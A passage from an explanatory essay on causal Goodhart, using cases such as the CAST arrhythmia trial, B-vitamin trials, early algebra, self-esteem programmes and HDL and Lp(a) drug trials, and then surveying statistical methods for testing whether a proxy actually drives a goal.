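| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the patients on the drugs would have died, so there were about 37 extra deaths. A useless proxy can't explain these deaths by itself, because a drug that only removed harmless beats would have left the death rate unchanged. Unless extra beats protect the heart, the drugs must have killed patients through some effect other than removing them.

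In 1991 the investigators still did not know what that route was. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, attributes the deaths to scars and to areas of heart muscle still short of blood. If so, the harm depended on the patient as well as the drug. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accordingly argues that doctors were right to stop giving flecainide to patients like those in CAST, but wrong to extend the ban to many other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence.

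CAST does not show whether suppressing the extra beats did any good. Suppose that extra beats caused half of the 26 deaths expected without the drugs, and that suppressing them saved those 13 patients. The drugs would then have caused 50 deaths through their other effects, rather than 37, and the table would look the same. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses these drugs as an example of the surrogate paradox. It adds that a treatment can improve the proxy in some patients and affect the outcome in others, which an average for the whole group would not reveal.

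Trials of other drugs offer limited evidence on whether suppressing extra beats prevents deaths. Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993), in *Effects of Prophylactic Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, pooled 138 trials. Drugs of the class that includes encainide and flecainide raised the odds of death by 14%, while beta-blockers lowered them by 19%. Maloney notes that the benefit of beta-blockers is apparently unrelated to any suppression of extra beats. Amiodarone, from another class, lowered the odds of death by 29% in a much smaller set of trials. It also reduced fibrillation and arrhythmic death in the Canadian trial *Randomised trial of outcome after myocardial infarction*, which enrolled patients with frequent or repeated extra beats. In a European trial that DiMarco discusses, it reduced arrhythmic deaths but left total deaths unchanged. Because amiodarone acts on the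 heart in several ways, its successes do not show that removing the extra beats helped.

Data from CAST itself provide weak evidence against the proxy. Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991), in *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, found that among patients taking the drugs, those with more extra beats were more likely to die, but found no such pattern among patients taking the placebo. The evidence is weak because few patients in the placebo group died, and that group included only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress.

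Those patients were also at lower risk to begin with. The 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths than the 1,173 whose extra beats were hard to suppress. Most of the gap remained after adjustment for age, heart function and medical history. Without a placebo group, a doctor could therefore have seen that patients who responded to the drugs lived longer, and credited the drugs.

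The graph that fits best has a damaged heart as the common cause X and a harmful arrow that bypasses the proxy:

M ← X → G, A → M, and A → G

There is very good evidence that the drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) reduced survival (the arrow from A to G). Whether suppressing arrhythmias itself affects survival (an arrow from M to G) remains unclear. CAST proves only that the drugs were harmful, though it is often described as a plain case of mistaking correlation for causation.

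### Vitamins for homocysteine

Homocysteine is an amino acid in the blood, and people with more of it have more heart attacks and strokes. *Homocysteine and Risk of Ischemic Heart Disease and Stroke* (Homocysteine Studies Collaboration, 2002) pooled observational studies and found that people with 25% lower levels had about 11% less heart disease and 19% fewer strokes. *Complex Effects of B-Vitamin Combinations on Cardiovascular Diseases* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory evidence for a plausible mechanism, in which high homocysteine activates platelets (which help blood to clot) and impairs the lining of blood vessels.

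A way to lower homocysteine was easy to find, because the body uses folic acid and vitamins B6 and B12 to process it. *Reconciling the Evidence on Serum Homocysteine and Ischaemic Heart Disease* lists 14 placebo-controlled trials of these vitamins, with 39,597 participants in total. The largest, a British trial called SEARCH, followed 12,064 people with heart disease for seven years.

In the eight large trials combined in *Effects of Lowering Homocysteine Levels With B Vitamins* (Clarke, Halsey and colleagues, 2010), the vitamins lowered homocysteine, the proxy, by about a quarter. If the whole observed relationship between homocysteine and disease were causal, heart disease should have fallen by about 11% and strokes by 19%.

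Heart attacks hardly changed. Ren and colleagues pooled 13 trials with 68,363 participants and found a risk ratio of 0.97, meaning that people who took the vitamins had 3% fewer heart attacks than those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.91 to 1.03. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, and excludes the 0.89 that the observational studies would suggest.

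For strokes, the trials leave more room for a benefit. Reviewers disagree about whether there is one, though their estimates are close together:

- Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of B-vitamin Supplementation on Stroke*, found a risk ratio of 0.91 in 18 trials, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.01.
- A 2016 analysis of 20 folic acid trials, which *Homocysteine and Multiple Health Outcomes* includes, gave 0.89, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.97.
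- A 2025 analysis of 45 trials, which *The Proposed Vitamin D–Homocysteine Relationship in Cardiometabolic Health* describes, gave 0.85, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.96. It found no reduction in coronary heart disease.
- Ren and colleagues found 0.91, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.04.

Two of these four intervals exclude 1, so those two results count as statistically significant, but all four are compatible with a reduction of about a tenth. The reviews share many trials, so their results are not independent.

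The clearest benefit comes from China, where the government did not require producers to add folic acid to food. Huo, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Efficacy of Folic Acid Therapy in Primary Prevention of Stroke Among Adults With Hypertension in China*, gave 20,702 people a blood pressure drug, either alone or with folic acid. Over about four and a half years, 3.4% of those on the drug alone had a first stroke, compared with 2.7% of those who also took folic acid. Ren and colleagues report fewer strokes among people without existing cardiovascular disease, but that result comes entirely from this trial.

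Some of the other trials were poor tests. *Role of hyperhomocysteinemia in atherosclerosis* describes an American-led trial called VISP, which compared a high dose of the vitamins with a low dose and had no placebo group. Strokes recurred in 9.2% of the high-dose group and 8.8% of the low-dose group. The low dose may already have provided whatever benefit there was, and the high dose lowered homocysteine by only 2 micromoles per litre more than the low dose did.

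For heart attacks, causal Goodhart proper is the simplest explanation. People with poor kidney function, for example, tend to have both higher homocysteine and more cardiovascular disease, and vitamins do not repair the kidneys. Alternatively, the vitamins may have done some harm that cancelled a benefit. A Norwegian trial of 3,749 heart attack survivors did suggest possible harm. The treatment may also have come too late for people whose arteries were already badly diseased. And if homocysteine causes heart attacks by activating platelets, aspirin could have hidden the benefit of lowering it. At least 80% of participants in SEARCH, the Norwegian trial and another large trial, HOPE-2, were taking aspirin or a similar drug.

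Lowering homocysteine, the proxy, may modestly reduce the risk of stroke, or folic acid may prevent strokes by some other route. Vitamin trials cannot easily separate these explanations, because the same pill lowers homocysteine and could also act by the other route. Homocysteine could also be a cause of strokes but not of heart attacks, so the proxy has to be judged separately for each goal.

### Algebra for everyone

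American pupils traditionally began algebra in ninth grade, at about 14. Those who began a year earlier did better in mathematics later and were more likely to go to college. Since advanced courses build on algebra, reformers argued that starting early would open those courses to more pupils, including many from poor families whom schools had kept out. The proxy M is taking algebra in eighth grade, and the goal G is later achievement in mathematics. The likely common cause X is how good pupils already were at mathematics, which schools had used to decide who could start early.

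Clotfelter, Ladd and Vigdor (2012), in *The Aftermath of Accelerating Algebra*, studied Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a North Carolina school district that began moving many more pupils into early algebra in 2002/03. Among pupils with middling results, the share taking it in eighth grade rose from half to 85% and then fell back to its old level within five years. Clotfelter and colleagues could therefore compare similar pupils whose chances of taking early algebra differed because they were born in different years. The reversal made the test stronger, because a steady trend in the district's schools might have coincided with the rise but would not have reversed when the policy did.

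Pupils affected by the policy scored significantly lower on the Algebra I test. They were no more likely to pass the next courses, Geometry and Algebra II, on a college-preparatory timetable, and by some measures they were less likely to.

Poor implementation explains some of the harm. In the first year the district assigned less qualified teachers to Algebra I, but Clotfelter and colleagues calculate that this accounts for only a small part of the harm. The 2015 version of *The Aftermath of Accelerating Algebra*, which covers two districts, found no average benefit under any of its statistical models. Early algebra harmed the weakest pupils and was harmless or helpful for stronger ones. *Algebra for 8th Graders* (Clotfelter, Ladd and Vigdor, 2012), which uses data from ten districts, found that early algebra harmed pupils in the bottom 60% by earlier achievement.

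This differs from the arrhythmia case, because here the lever and the proxy are almost the same thing. A district that puts a pupil in an algebra class has changed M itself, and it is hard to blame the damage on a route that bypasses M. Early algebra does affect later achievement, but the sign of the effect depends on how well prepared the pupil is:

M ← X → G, and M → G (positive for well-prepared pupils, negative for others)

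Before the policy, schools mostly gave early algebra to the pupils it suited, so the records overstated the benefit of extending it to others for two reasons. First, the original pupils were able and would have done well anyway. Crediting the course with that success is causal Goodhart. Second, they gained more from the course than the pupils who joined later, so even a perfect estimate of its effect on the original pupils would have misled a district.

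In 1997 Chicago abolished remedial mathematics in ninth grade and put every pupil into algebra. *College Preparatory Curriculum for All* (Allensworth, Nomi and colleagues, 2009) compared year groups before and after the change. More pupils earned a credit in algebra, but more also failed, test scores did not rise, and pupils were no more likely to go to college. *The Unintended Consequences of an Algebra-for-All Policy on High-Skill Students* (Nomi, 2012) found that able pupils' scores fell in schools that responded by mixing abilities in one class. These pupils would have taken algebra anyway, so the harm to them came from how the policy was carried out rather than from taking algebra.

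From 2003, Chicago gave pupils who scored below the national median on an eighth-grade test two periods of algebra a day instead of one. *Intensive Math Instruction and Educational Attainment* (Cortes, Goodman and Nomi, 2015) compared pupils just below the cut-off with otherwise similar pupils just above it. The extra teaching raised later test scores, high school graduation and college enrollment. "Taking algebra" can therefore mean taking courses with quite different effects, much as "lowering total cholesterol" can mean following different diets. The better results also mean that some of the earlier disappointment was due to how Chicago taught the course, though nobody has shown that a double period would make algebra in eighth grade successful.

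Selecting pupils more carefully has had mixed results. Wake County, also in North Carolina, began using earlier test scores to decide who should take the faster route. *Early Math Coursework and College Readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2015) again compared pupils on either side of the cut-off. Acceleration raised the chance of taking and passing geometry in ninth grade by more than 30 percentage points, but it lowered course grades in middle school and had no clear effect on test scores. Most of the accelerated pupils had dropped back to the normal route by high school. The policy had some success if the goal is access to advanced courses, but there is little sign that it led pupils to know more mathematics.

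### Self-esteem in schools

In 1986 California set up a task force to promote self-esteem. John Vasconcellos, the state legislator behind it, hoped that higher self-esteem would reduce crime, teenage pregnancy, drug abuse and school failure. For schools, M is a pupil's self-esteem, usually a score on a questionnaire, and G is achievement. Their correlation is typically estimated at around 0.2, so differences in self-esteem account for about 4% of the variation in achievement. Supporters reasoned that pupils who believed in themselves would try harder and give up less easily, and schools adopted lessons and exercises to raise self-esteem.

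Baumeister, Campbell and colleagues (2003) reviewed the evidence in *Does High Self-Esteem Cause Better Performance, Interpersonal Success, Happiness, or Healthier Lifestyles?* They gave more weight to objective measures, such as grades and test scores, than to self-reports, because people with high self-esteem also tend to describe their looks, popularity and abilities favourably. This tendency can make self-esteem scores correlate with self-reports of almost anything else.

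The review found little evidence that self-esteem raises achievement. One study it discusses tested more than 23,000 pupils in tenth grade and again in twelfth. Self-esteem in tenth grade only weakly predicted achievement two years later, and achievement predicted later self-esteem only slightly better. Other studies suggested that the two share common causes, such as ability and family background, and some suggested that good grades raise self-esteem. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that programmes to boost self-esteem had not been shown to improve school results. They found a strong link between self-esteem and happiness, but noted that the direction of causation was uncertain there too.

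*Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students by Bolstering Their Self-Esteem* (Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which students with low grades in a psychology course received weekly emails with review questions. Some of them, chosen at random, also received messages encouraging them to keep up their sense of self-worth. The weakest students who got those messages did worse on the final exam than similar students who did not. Even if self-esteem has no effect on exam performance, that would not explain the drop. Perhaps the messages suggested that grades mattered less, so students worked less, in which case the method used to raise self-esteem caused the harm. But the experiment tested only one set of messages in one course, so it is weak evidence about self-esteem programmes in general.

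Other evidence is more favourable. *Changing Self-Esteem in Children and Adolescents* (Haney and Durlak, 1998) pooled studies of about 116 programmes and found that those designed to raise self-esteem did so by about half a standard deviation. Programmes that raised it more also tended to improve behaviour and school results. However, many programmes also taught other skills, and a skill such as reading could be a common cause of higher marks and higher self-esteem.

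Later reviews have used studies that follow the same people over time. Valentine, DuBois and Cooper (2004), in *The Relation Between Self-Beliefs and Academic Achievement*, found that among pupils who started at the same level of achievement, those whose beliefs about themselves were one standard deviation more positive went on to do about 0.08 standard deviations better. The effect was larger for beliefs about schoolwork than for general self-esteem. Orth and Robins (2022), in *Is High Self-Esteem Beneficial?*, argue from a larger body of such studies that Baumeister and colleagues were too pessimistic, and that high self-esteem brings small benefits at school, at work, in relationships and in health. These studies are better than ones that measure people only once, but they still depend on having measured the common causes. Pupils with the same marks and different self-esteem may also differ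 in motivation or in how much help they get at home.

On present evidence, most of the correlation between self-esteem and achievement probably comes from common causes and from the effect of achievement on self-esteem. A school that used the correlation to predict the benefit of a programme to raise self-esteem would therefore be making the causal Goodhart mistake. The evidence cannot rule out a small effect of self-esteem on achievement. But even if all of the 0.08 were causal, a programme that raised self-esteem by half a standard deviation would raise achievement by only 0.04 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A simple randomized trial would need nearly 10,000 pupils in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

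## Can existing data show whether the proxy drives the goal?

A school would need nearly 20,000 pupils to test a self-esteem programme, but it may already have years of records. Several causal graphs fit records of the proxy M and the goal G alone equally well, as the four office models did. A third variable can help if the analyst knows how it is connected to the other two. With records of the common cause X, the analyst can compare people who are alike in X. Without them, a variable that shifts M for unrelated reasons can sometimes show whether M drives G.

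### Adjusting for a common cause

Cartwright's comparison of equally healthy people with and without an insurance policy was an adjustment for health. The same method gives the effect of setting M:

P(G | do(M = m)) = Σ P(G | M = m, X = x) P(X = x)

Pearl's back-door criterion uses the graph to check whether the variables in X are sufficient. A back-door path is any path between M and G that starts with an arrow into M, such as M ← X → G. X is sufficient if it contains no effects of M and its variables together block every back-door path. Adjusting for a variable blocks any path through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path, in which case adjusting opens the path.

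In the office where late hours have no effect, hours are motivation plus noise, output is twice motivation plus separate noise, and the observed slope of output on hours is 1. An analyst who knew everyone's motivation could subtract the part of their hours and output that motivation predicts, leaving only the two noise terms. These are independent, so the adjusted slope is 0, the true effect.

But nobody can record motivation itself. Suppose the analyst has a questionnaire score equal to motivation plus an error with variance 1, so the score has variance 2.

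1. M has a variance of 2. The part that the score predicts is the square of their covariance divided by the variance of the score, 1² ÷ 2 = 0.5, which leaves 1.5.
2. M and G have a covariance of 2. The score accounts for 1 × 2 ÷ 2 = 1 of it, which leaves 1.
3. The adjusted slope is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67.

The questionnaire has removed only a third of the error. With an error of variance v, the adjusted slope is 2v/(1 + 2v), so better measurement helps:

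| What the analyst adjusts for | Error variance | Adjusted slope (true effect 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1 |
| One questionnaire | 1 | 0.67 |
| The average of four | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The average of ten | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Motivation itself | 0 | 0 |

The averages work this well only if the errors are independent, but someone who exaggerates their enthusiasm on one form will probably do so on the next. Including more staff would not help either, because it would only make the estimate of 0.67 more precise.

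Bigger and colleagues had this problem when they studied extra heartbeats. The beats still predicted death after they adjusted for how well the heart pumped. We would expect that if the beats were dangerous, but also if they were harmless and the measure of pumping captured only part of the damage to the heart.

### Variables to leave out

Adjusting for some of the variables in the records makes the estimate worse, such as those through which M affects G. For example, a study of education and wages that compares only people in the same type of job leaves out whatever education adds by getting people into better-paid jobs.

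Colliders are another kind. Suppose that hours and output are unrelated in a different office, each with a variance of 1, and that the staff bonus is their sum plus noise of variance 1. Among people with the same bonus, those who stayed later produced less on average. Adjusting for the bonus therefore gives a slope of −0.5 between hours and output, even though the two are unrelated.

Even adjusting for a variable that comes before M can make the estimate worse. In the office where motivation drives both hours and output, suppose that train timetables account for all the noise in hours. If the analyst adjusts for the timetables, the remaining differences in hours all come from motivation, so the slope rises from 1 to 2 and the error doubles. The analyst can instead get the right answer by using the timetables as an instrument, as described below.

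### Looking for hidden common causes

A negative control is an outcome that M cannot affect but that shares the suspected common causes. If M still predicts it, something other than M is responsible. Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one in 2006 to check claims that flu vaccination greatly reduced deaths among older people. Among 72,527 people aged 65 or over, the risk of death during the flu season was 0.56 times as high for vaccinated people as for unvaccinated people. Before the season, when the vaccine had almost no flu to prevent, the ratio was 0.39, so the vaccinated people must already have been healthier. Passing such a test is less informative than failing it, because the chosen outcome may not share the common cause that matters.

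Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to produce the whole association. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether some hidden trait made people both smoke and get lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Cornfield's group showed that, if smoking had no effect on that risk, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could identify such a trait.

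Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a similar measure in 2017, the E-value. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

R + √(R × (R − 1))

A hidden cause could explain the association completely only if at least one of its links with M and G, also measured as risk ratios, were at least as large as the E-value. For smoking and lung cancer, the E-value is about 17.5. For homocysteine and heart disease it is only about 1.5, using the 11% difference in risk from the pooled observational studies. Poor kidney function or some other unmeasured illness could easily be linked that strongly to both, which would be enough to explain the association, though the calculation does not show that such a cause exists.

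### Instruments

An instrument, written Z here, is a variable in the records that works like a clean lever, although nobody has to pull it for the purpose:

Z → M → G, and M ← X → G

Like a clean lever, Z must share no causes with G and must affect G only through M. Z must also shift M, but it doesn't have to determine M completely.

In a linear model, the effect of M on G is then the effect of Z on G divided by the effect of Z on M, as with a clean lever. In the office where an extra hour of work raises output by 0.25, the instrument might be a railway's decision to cancel an early evening train, which keeps the staff who use that line at work longer. The analyst doesn't need data on motivation, because the cancellation affects motivated and unmotivated people alike.

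We can confirm from the records that the train cancellation changed people's hours, but we can't fully confirm that it shared no causes with output and affected output only through hours. Small violations of these assumptions bias the estimate more when the instrument is weak. Suppose the cancellation lengthened hours by only 0.1 and also raised output by 0.05 because the later train was quiet enough to work on. Output would rise by 0.025 through the longer hours and by 0.05 through work done on the train. Dividing the total of 0.075 by 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.75, three times the true effect of 0.25.

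Medical researchers often use genes as instruments, a method called Mendelian randomization. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes one of them, picked by chance, to a child. A variant that raises some substance in the blood is therefore usually unrelated to smoking, diet and income, and a disease in middle age can't change which variant a person has. There are exceptions, since variants differ between ancestral groups. *Predicting trial results from human genetic data*, an October 2025 essay by a researcher in the field, mentions that people may also choose partners who resemble them.

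### HDL and LDL cholesterol

The best-known use of the method concerns HDL, the "good" cholesterol. The example of total cholesterol as an ambiguous target assumed that HDL prevents heart disease, and observational studies seemed to support this. *CANHEART*, an article on HDL as a risk factor, reports that people whose HDL was one standard deviation higher had 38% lower odds of a heart attack.

*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) tested this with two instruments. The first was a variant of the LIPG gene that raises HDL. About 2.6% of people carry it. If the observational relationship were causal, carriers should have had 0.87 times the usual odds of a heart attack. Among 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not, carriers had 0.99 times the usual odds (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

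We calculate the ratio estimate from these numbers using logarithms, because odds ratios multiply instead of adding. The expected ratio of 0.87 implies that carriers' HDL was about 0.29 standard deviations higher, since 0.62 to the power 0.29 is 0.87. Dividing the logarithm of 0.99 by 0.29 and converting back gives an odds ratio of about 0.97 per standard deviation of HDL, or almost no effect. The same calculation turns the interval into roughly 0.64 to 1.43, so data on the variant alone could not rule out a considerable benefit.

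The second instrument was a score combining 14 common variants affecting HDL. Voight and colleagues also built a score from 13 variants affecting LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, to check that the method could detect a cause when there was one.

| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio for heart attack, observational | Odds ratio for heart attack, genetic score |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
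| LDL | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

For HDL, most of the apparent benefit disappeared in the genetic estimate, although the interval is again wide. For LDL, the genetic estimate was larger than the observational one, probably because people with variants that raise LDL have higher levels from birth, and a blood test in middle age is an imperfect measure of their LDL over the preceding decades.

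### Genes with several effects

The LIPG result has since changed. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* reports an odds ratio of 0.90 for the variant (interval 0.86 to 0.95) in data with 122,733 cases of coronary artery disease. By the calculation above, that is about 0.70 for a standard deviation of HDL, not far from the observational 0.62. The first study was too small to distinguish an odds ratio of 0.90 from 1.

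This doesn't settle the matter in favour of HDL, because LIPG does more than one thing. An early analysis of 25,012 people found no significant link between the variant and triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* used far larger samples and found that carriers have higher triglycerides too. Higher triglycerides would hardly protect the heart, so they do not explain the lower risk. But the variant, which in 2012 appeared to change only HDL, has at least one other effect and may have more that nobody has measured.

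Geneticists call this pleiotropy. It adds the same term to the calculation as an unclean lever does:

ratio estimate = effect of M on G + (effect of Z on G by other routes) ÷ (effect of Z on M)

*Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol* explains that this is a serious problem for HDL and triglycerides, because many of the relevant variants affect several kinds of particle at once. The evidence is more consistent for LDL, since both rare mutations and common variants that raise it are associated with more disease.

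Using many variants helps because if a dozen genes raise LDL in different ways and all give about the same ratio, their side effects would have to match by coincidence to produce a false result. MR-Egger, a method Jack Bowden and colleagues published in 2015, plots each variant's effect on G against its effect on M. If the variants affect G only through M, the line through the points should pass through zero, because a variant that does nothing to M should do nothing to G. If the line misses zero, the side effects do not cancel out, but the line's slope can still give the effect of M on G. This correction assumes that variants with large effects on M do not also tend to have large side effects, which is hard to check.

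### What the drug trials found

Several companies developed drugs that raise HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. The ILLUMINATE trial reported results for torcetrapib in 2007, dal-OUTCOMES for dalcetrapib in 2012, and REVEAL for anacetrapib in 2017.

| Drug | Patients | Change in HDL | Change in LDL or similar | Main cardiovascular outcome, drug against placebo |
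|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | LDL −25% | Hazard ratio 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +31 to 40% (placebo +4 to 11%) | Little change | Hazard ratio 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | Non-HDL cholesterol −18% | Rate ratio 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

Torcetrapib also increased deaths by 58%. It raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, so, like the drugs for irregular heartbeats, it may have done harm by a route unrelated to the proxy. Dalcetrapib changed little besides HDL, so it is a better test of whether raising HDL helps, and it did not benefit patients.

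Anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by 9%. It raised HDL by 43 mg/dL, nearly three standard deviations. If the observational relationship were causal and continued that far, the odds of a heart attack would have fallen by about three quarters. The drug also lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which is mostly LDL, by 0.44 mmol/L. In statin trials, lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L prevents about a fifth of major vascular events, so a reduction of 0.44 mmol/L should prevent about 9%, which leaves little of anacetrapib's benefit that could come from raising HDL.

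*CANHEART* concludes that every HDL-raising drug of this type had failed. Anacetrapib is an exception, but it isn't evidence that raising HDL helps. *Predicting trial results from human genetic data* says that the CETP trials confirmed the genetic prediction. This gives the genetic evidence too much credit, since torcetrapib had failed more than five years before Voight and colleagues published, and Roche stopped the dalcetrapib trial in the month they published. Some geneticists also blame the failures on the individual drugs, because they differed so much in their effects on lipids, blood pressure and disease. On that view, blocking CETP could still be useful, but as a way of lowering LDL.

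For LDL, genetic evidence did lead to effective drugs. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues found that Black Americans with a disabling mutation in the gene PCSK9 had 28% lower LDL and 88% less coronary heart disease. Drugs that block the PCSK9 protein later reduced heart attacks in people who already had heart disease. The American College of Cardiology's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025) reports a trial in which one of these drugs, evolocumab, also improved outcomes in people who had never had a heart attack or stroke. Statins lower LDL by a different mechanism and also prevent heart attacks. When interventions with different side effects give similar results for each unit of change in the proxy, the proxy is probably causing those results.

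### Lipoprotein(a)

The first large trial of a drug designed to lower lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), reported in November 2026 and is a more demanding test. Lp(a) is a particle like LDL with an extra protein attached. Inherited differences in one gene, LPA, largely determine how much of it a person has. In 2009 Pia Kamstrup and colleagues in Copenhagen used LPA as an instrument and estimated that each doubling of Lp(a) raised the risk of a heart attack by 22%, more than the 8% they found by comparing blood levels directly. This time the genetic evidence suggested that Lp(a) was a cause of heart attacks, and it was available long before the trial's result.

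HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) describes the trial, in which 8,322 people with cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a) received monthly injections of pelacarsen or a placebo. After a year, the median Lp(a) level was 64.4 nmol/L with the drug and 233.4 with the placebo. Over a median follow-up of 4.7 years, 12.3% of the pelacarsen group and 12.1% of the placebo group had a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event.

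Those percentages imply a risk ratio of about 1.02, with an interval from roughly 0.91 to 1.14. The expected benefit was much larger. The difference in Lp(a) was nearly two doublings, and Kamstrup's estimate implies about 30% fewer heart attacks for a lifelong difference of that size. The trial was large enough to detect a smaller benefit. *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)* (Blaha, 2026) gives its target as 993 major cardiovascular events. That many events give a trial a better than 90% chance of detecting a 20% reduction.

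BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026) reports that 35.1% of patients on pelacarsen and 18.3% on placebo stopped treatment early. Even if those who stopped had gained nothing, a 20% benefit among the rest would have produced a benefit of about 13% overall, which is still outside the interval. Patients who took the drug without interruption did no better than those who took placebo without interruption, but that comparison is weaker evidence because people who keep taking a drug may differ from those who stop.

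NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) lists several explanations for pelacarsen's failure, including that Lp(a) is only a marker for something else. That would make pelacarsen a case of causal Goodhart, but it would not explain why variants of the LPA gene predict heart disease. If Lp(a) is harmless, LPA must affect the heart by some other route. It could, because the common variants change the size of the particle's extra protein as well as the number of particles, while pelacarsen reduces only the number.

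Another explanation is timing. Genetic studies compare people whose Lp(a) has differed since birth, whereas the trial lowered it for five years in people whose arteries were already diseased. In CNN's *Experimental drug fails to reduce heart risks despite lowering harmful cholesterol*, Steven Nissen, who led the study, suggests this and two other possible explanations: the patients' LDL was already well controlled, and Lp(a) may have to fall by 90 to 95% instead of nearly 80%. A cardiologist told NPR that the trial should perhaps have required higher Lp(a) at entry. The results give that idea little support, since among patients who started at 90 mg/dL or more, 12.3% of each group had an event.

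Results for olpasiran and lepodisiran, two drugs that lower Lp(a) further, should arrive in 2028 and 2029, according to BioSpace. If these drugs also fail, it will be harder to explain the failures by saying Lp(a) wasn't lowered enough, but trials in people with existing disease cannot rule out a benefit from treating people earlier.

A second genetic prediction failed in the same year. *Predicting trial results from human genetic data* argued in 2025 that blocking interleukin-6, a protein involved in inflammation, should reduce cardiovascular disease, and its author hoped a forthcoming trial would confirm this. Fierce Biotech's *Novo Nordisk left praying to Artemis and Hermes to salvage CKD program* reports that the interleukin-6 blocker ziltivekimab had a hazard ratio of 0.99, or almost no effect, in more than 6,300 people with chronic kidney disease. The investigators argued that these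 patients were too ill for a fair test, according to BioSpace's *Novo’s troubled cardio drug could find niche in less sick patients*.

Two failures do not discredit the method. The same essay cites analyses in which drugs with genetic support were two to three times as likely to succeed, although those analyses had the benefit of hindsight. The failures suggest, however, that a genetic result is more useful for rejecting a proxy than for approving one. If a lifetime of higher HDL makes little difference, five years of it is unlikely to help. But lowering Lp(a) for five years late in life may do nothing even if a lifetime of lower Lp(a) protects people. Even rejecting a proxy requires a large sample, as the LIPG case showed.

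### How often observational and randomized results agree

Most observational research relies on adjustment rather than genetic data, and researchers have compared its results with those of randomized trials on the same questions. Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues combined 14 such comparisons in a 2014 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. On average, the randomized estimates were 1.08 times the observational ones, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.22.

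This is reassuring about the average, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Lars Hemkens and colleagues (2016) looked at 16 questions for which an observational study of deaths had appeared before any trial, so trial results couldn't have influenced the observational researchers. In five, the two kinds of study disagreed about whether the treatment raised or lowered mortality. In nine, the trial result lay outside the observational study's confidence interval. The observational studies also made treatments look better than the trials did, by about 31% on the odds ratio.

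Estimates from existing data can be wrong even when the samples are large and the records detailed. Brett Gordon and colleagues (2019) used 15 Facebook experiments that randomly assigned who could see an advertisement. They then ignored the randomization and tried to recover the experimental results by comparing people who saw the advertisement with similar people who did not. They had data on hundreds of millions of users, but their estimates were often far from the experimental results and usually too high. People who spend more time online see more advertisements and also buy more online, and the recorded characteristics did not fully account for these differences.

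A long dispute about an American job-training programme shows how much estimates from existing data depend on the analyst's choices. In 1986 Robert LaLonde found that standard methods often failed to reproduce the programme's experimental result, which was the only reliable check on the estimates. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to that result by matching trainees with people who had similar earnings in earlier years. In 2005 Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd showed that this success depended heavily on which trainees and variables the analysis included.

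### Is the problem too hard to solve?

When Garrabrant introduced causal Goodhart in 2017, he suggested using statistical methods to infer the causal structure and check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening. Manheim objected, in an essay about AI safety, that inferring causal structure is NP-hard, which means that with every known method, the work in the hardest cases grows extremely fast as variables are added. Two variables allow only three causal graphs without loops, but ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. He added that even randomized trials would not reveal the structure unless they tested every combination of factors. Twenty on-off factors have more than a million combinations.

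The manager does not need the whole graph to find out whether late hours raise output. It is enough to block the back-door paths between those two variables. VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser proved in 2011 that this can be done without knowing how the other variables affect one another. If any set of the variables recorded before M is sufficient for adjustment, then so is the set of all the variables recorded before M that cause M, G or both. A randomized trial requires even less knowledge of the graph. If chance decides who stays late, the other factors will be similar in both groups on average, so the trial gives the average effect of late hours without testing every combination of those factors.

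The reply answers the point about computation but leaves the main difficulty, which is that VanderWeele and Shpitser's theorem applies only if some set of the measured variables is enough to control for confounding. The manager may have no record of motivation, and a faster computer would not supply one. An average can also hide opposite effects on different people, as it did with early algebra.

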